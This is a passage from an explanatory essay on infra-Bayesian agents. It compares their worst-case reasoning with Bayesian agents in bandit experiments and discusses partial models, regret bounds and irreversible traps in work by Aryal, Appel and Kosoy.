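| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

A Bayesian agent that puts the risk at 1% values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, so it prefers that arm to the other, which it values at 0.3. In a risky world, each pull of the higher-reward arm loses an expected 9.6 points relative to the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 and avoids it. With a correct prior, the greedy Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky setting and far better in the mostly safe one. By the same arithmetic, avoiding the higher-reward arm maximises expected reward only if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

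The task that Aryal and colleagues call a "trap bandit" contains no trap in the sense used here. Their program handles only stateless decisions, in which an action does not affect later options, so an agent that loses 1,000 points can still choose the better arm at the next step. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent's regret remains linear.

### The rule must still be true

Partial models would help the pessimistic agent whose models were all wrong about the indicator light. A partial model can omit the light and predict only, and correctly, that ordinary work gives a reward of 0.6 per step until someone pulls the lever. Because the model allows any outcome after that, pulling the lever has a worst-case value of 0, and an agent with only this model would not pull it.

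But the rule in a partial model can be false. If the agent's only model says that every digit in an even position is 0, a single 1 in an even position refutes it, and the regret bound no longer applies. Designers can use a weaker rule, for example that each digit in an even position is 0 with probability at least 0.99. A model that allows everything is certain to be true, but it doesn't guarantee any reward. Designers therefore have to find rules that are weak enough to be true and strong enough to be useful, which may be much easier than finding an exact model of the world.

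### Timid in one way, bold in another

An agent that chooses by the worst case can look timid. In the experiment with changing chances, the infra-Bayesian agent would never switch to the first action, however often it saw that action give more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior, arguing that an adversary could be making the action look attractive before lowering its reward.

In AXRP, Kosoy gives the more general answer that the agent assumes the worst only within each model. It can have a prior over many models and learn which of them hold. If the class also includes a model in which the first action's expected reward is always at least 0.6, and that model is true, Appel and Kosoy's benchmark rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and their algorithm has to approach the higher value. The agent can still choose between plans if one model allows every plan to get zero reward. With a prior weight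 of 0.05, that model adds 0.05 × 0 to the value of every plan, so it does not affect the choice.

Low regret does not ensure that the agent keeps using what it has learned, though. Suppose each round gives a reward of 0.5 for correctly predicting the digit in an even position and another 0.5 if the next digit, in an odd position, is 1. If the even-position digits are always 0 and the odd-position digits can be anything, the guaranteed reward is 0.5 per round. An agent could deliberately mispredict the even-position digits for as long as every odd-position digit so far has been 1. It would still receive 0.5 per round while this lasted, and its total regret could never exceed 0.5. There is no good reason for an algorithm to behave like this, but the regret bound does not exclude it.

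An agent that can learn from more optimistic models is also less cautious. Suppose its class contains two models, and work pays 0.6 in both. In the first, the lever may pay anything, while in the second it pays at least 0.9. If the second model is true, an agent that never pulls the lever has a regret of at least 0.3 per round. Every algorithm with low regret on this class must therefore try the lever at some point, unless it can find out what the lever does another way.

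If pulling the lever once permanently reduced all rewards to 0, both models would be false, because work would no longer give a reward of 0.6. Adding a true model wouldn't help, because Appel and Kosoy require a model to hold after every possible history, including those in which someone has already pulled the lever. A true model would therefore have to allow a reward of 0 for every action. The benchmark would then be 0, so an agent that pulled the lever in the first round would have no regret.

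Their result for decision processes with states has a similar limit. Every episode starts afresh, so the agent can get stuck only until the episode ends. Kosoy's earlier theorem about an agent with an advisor allows permanent traps, but only under a strict form of realisability.
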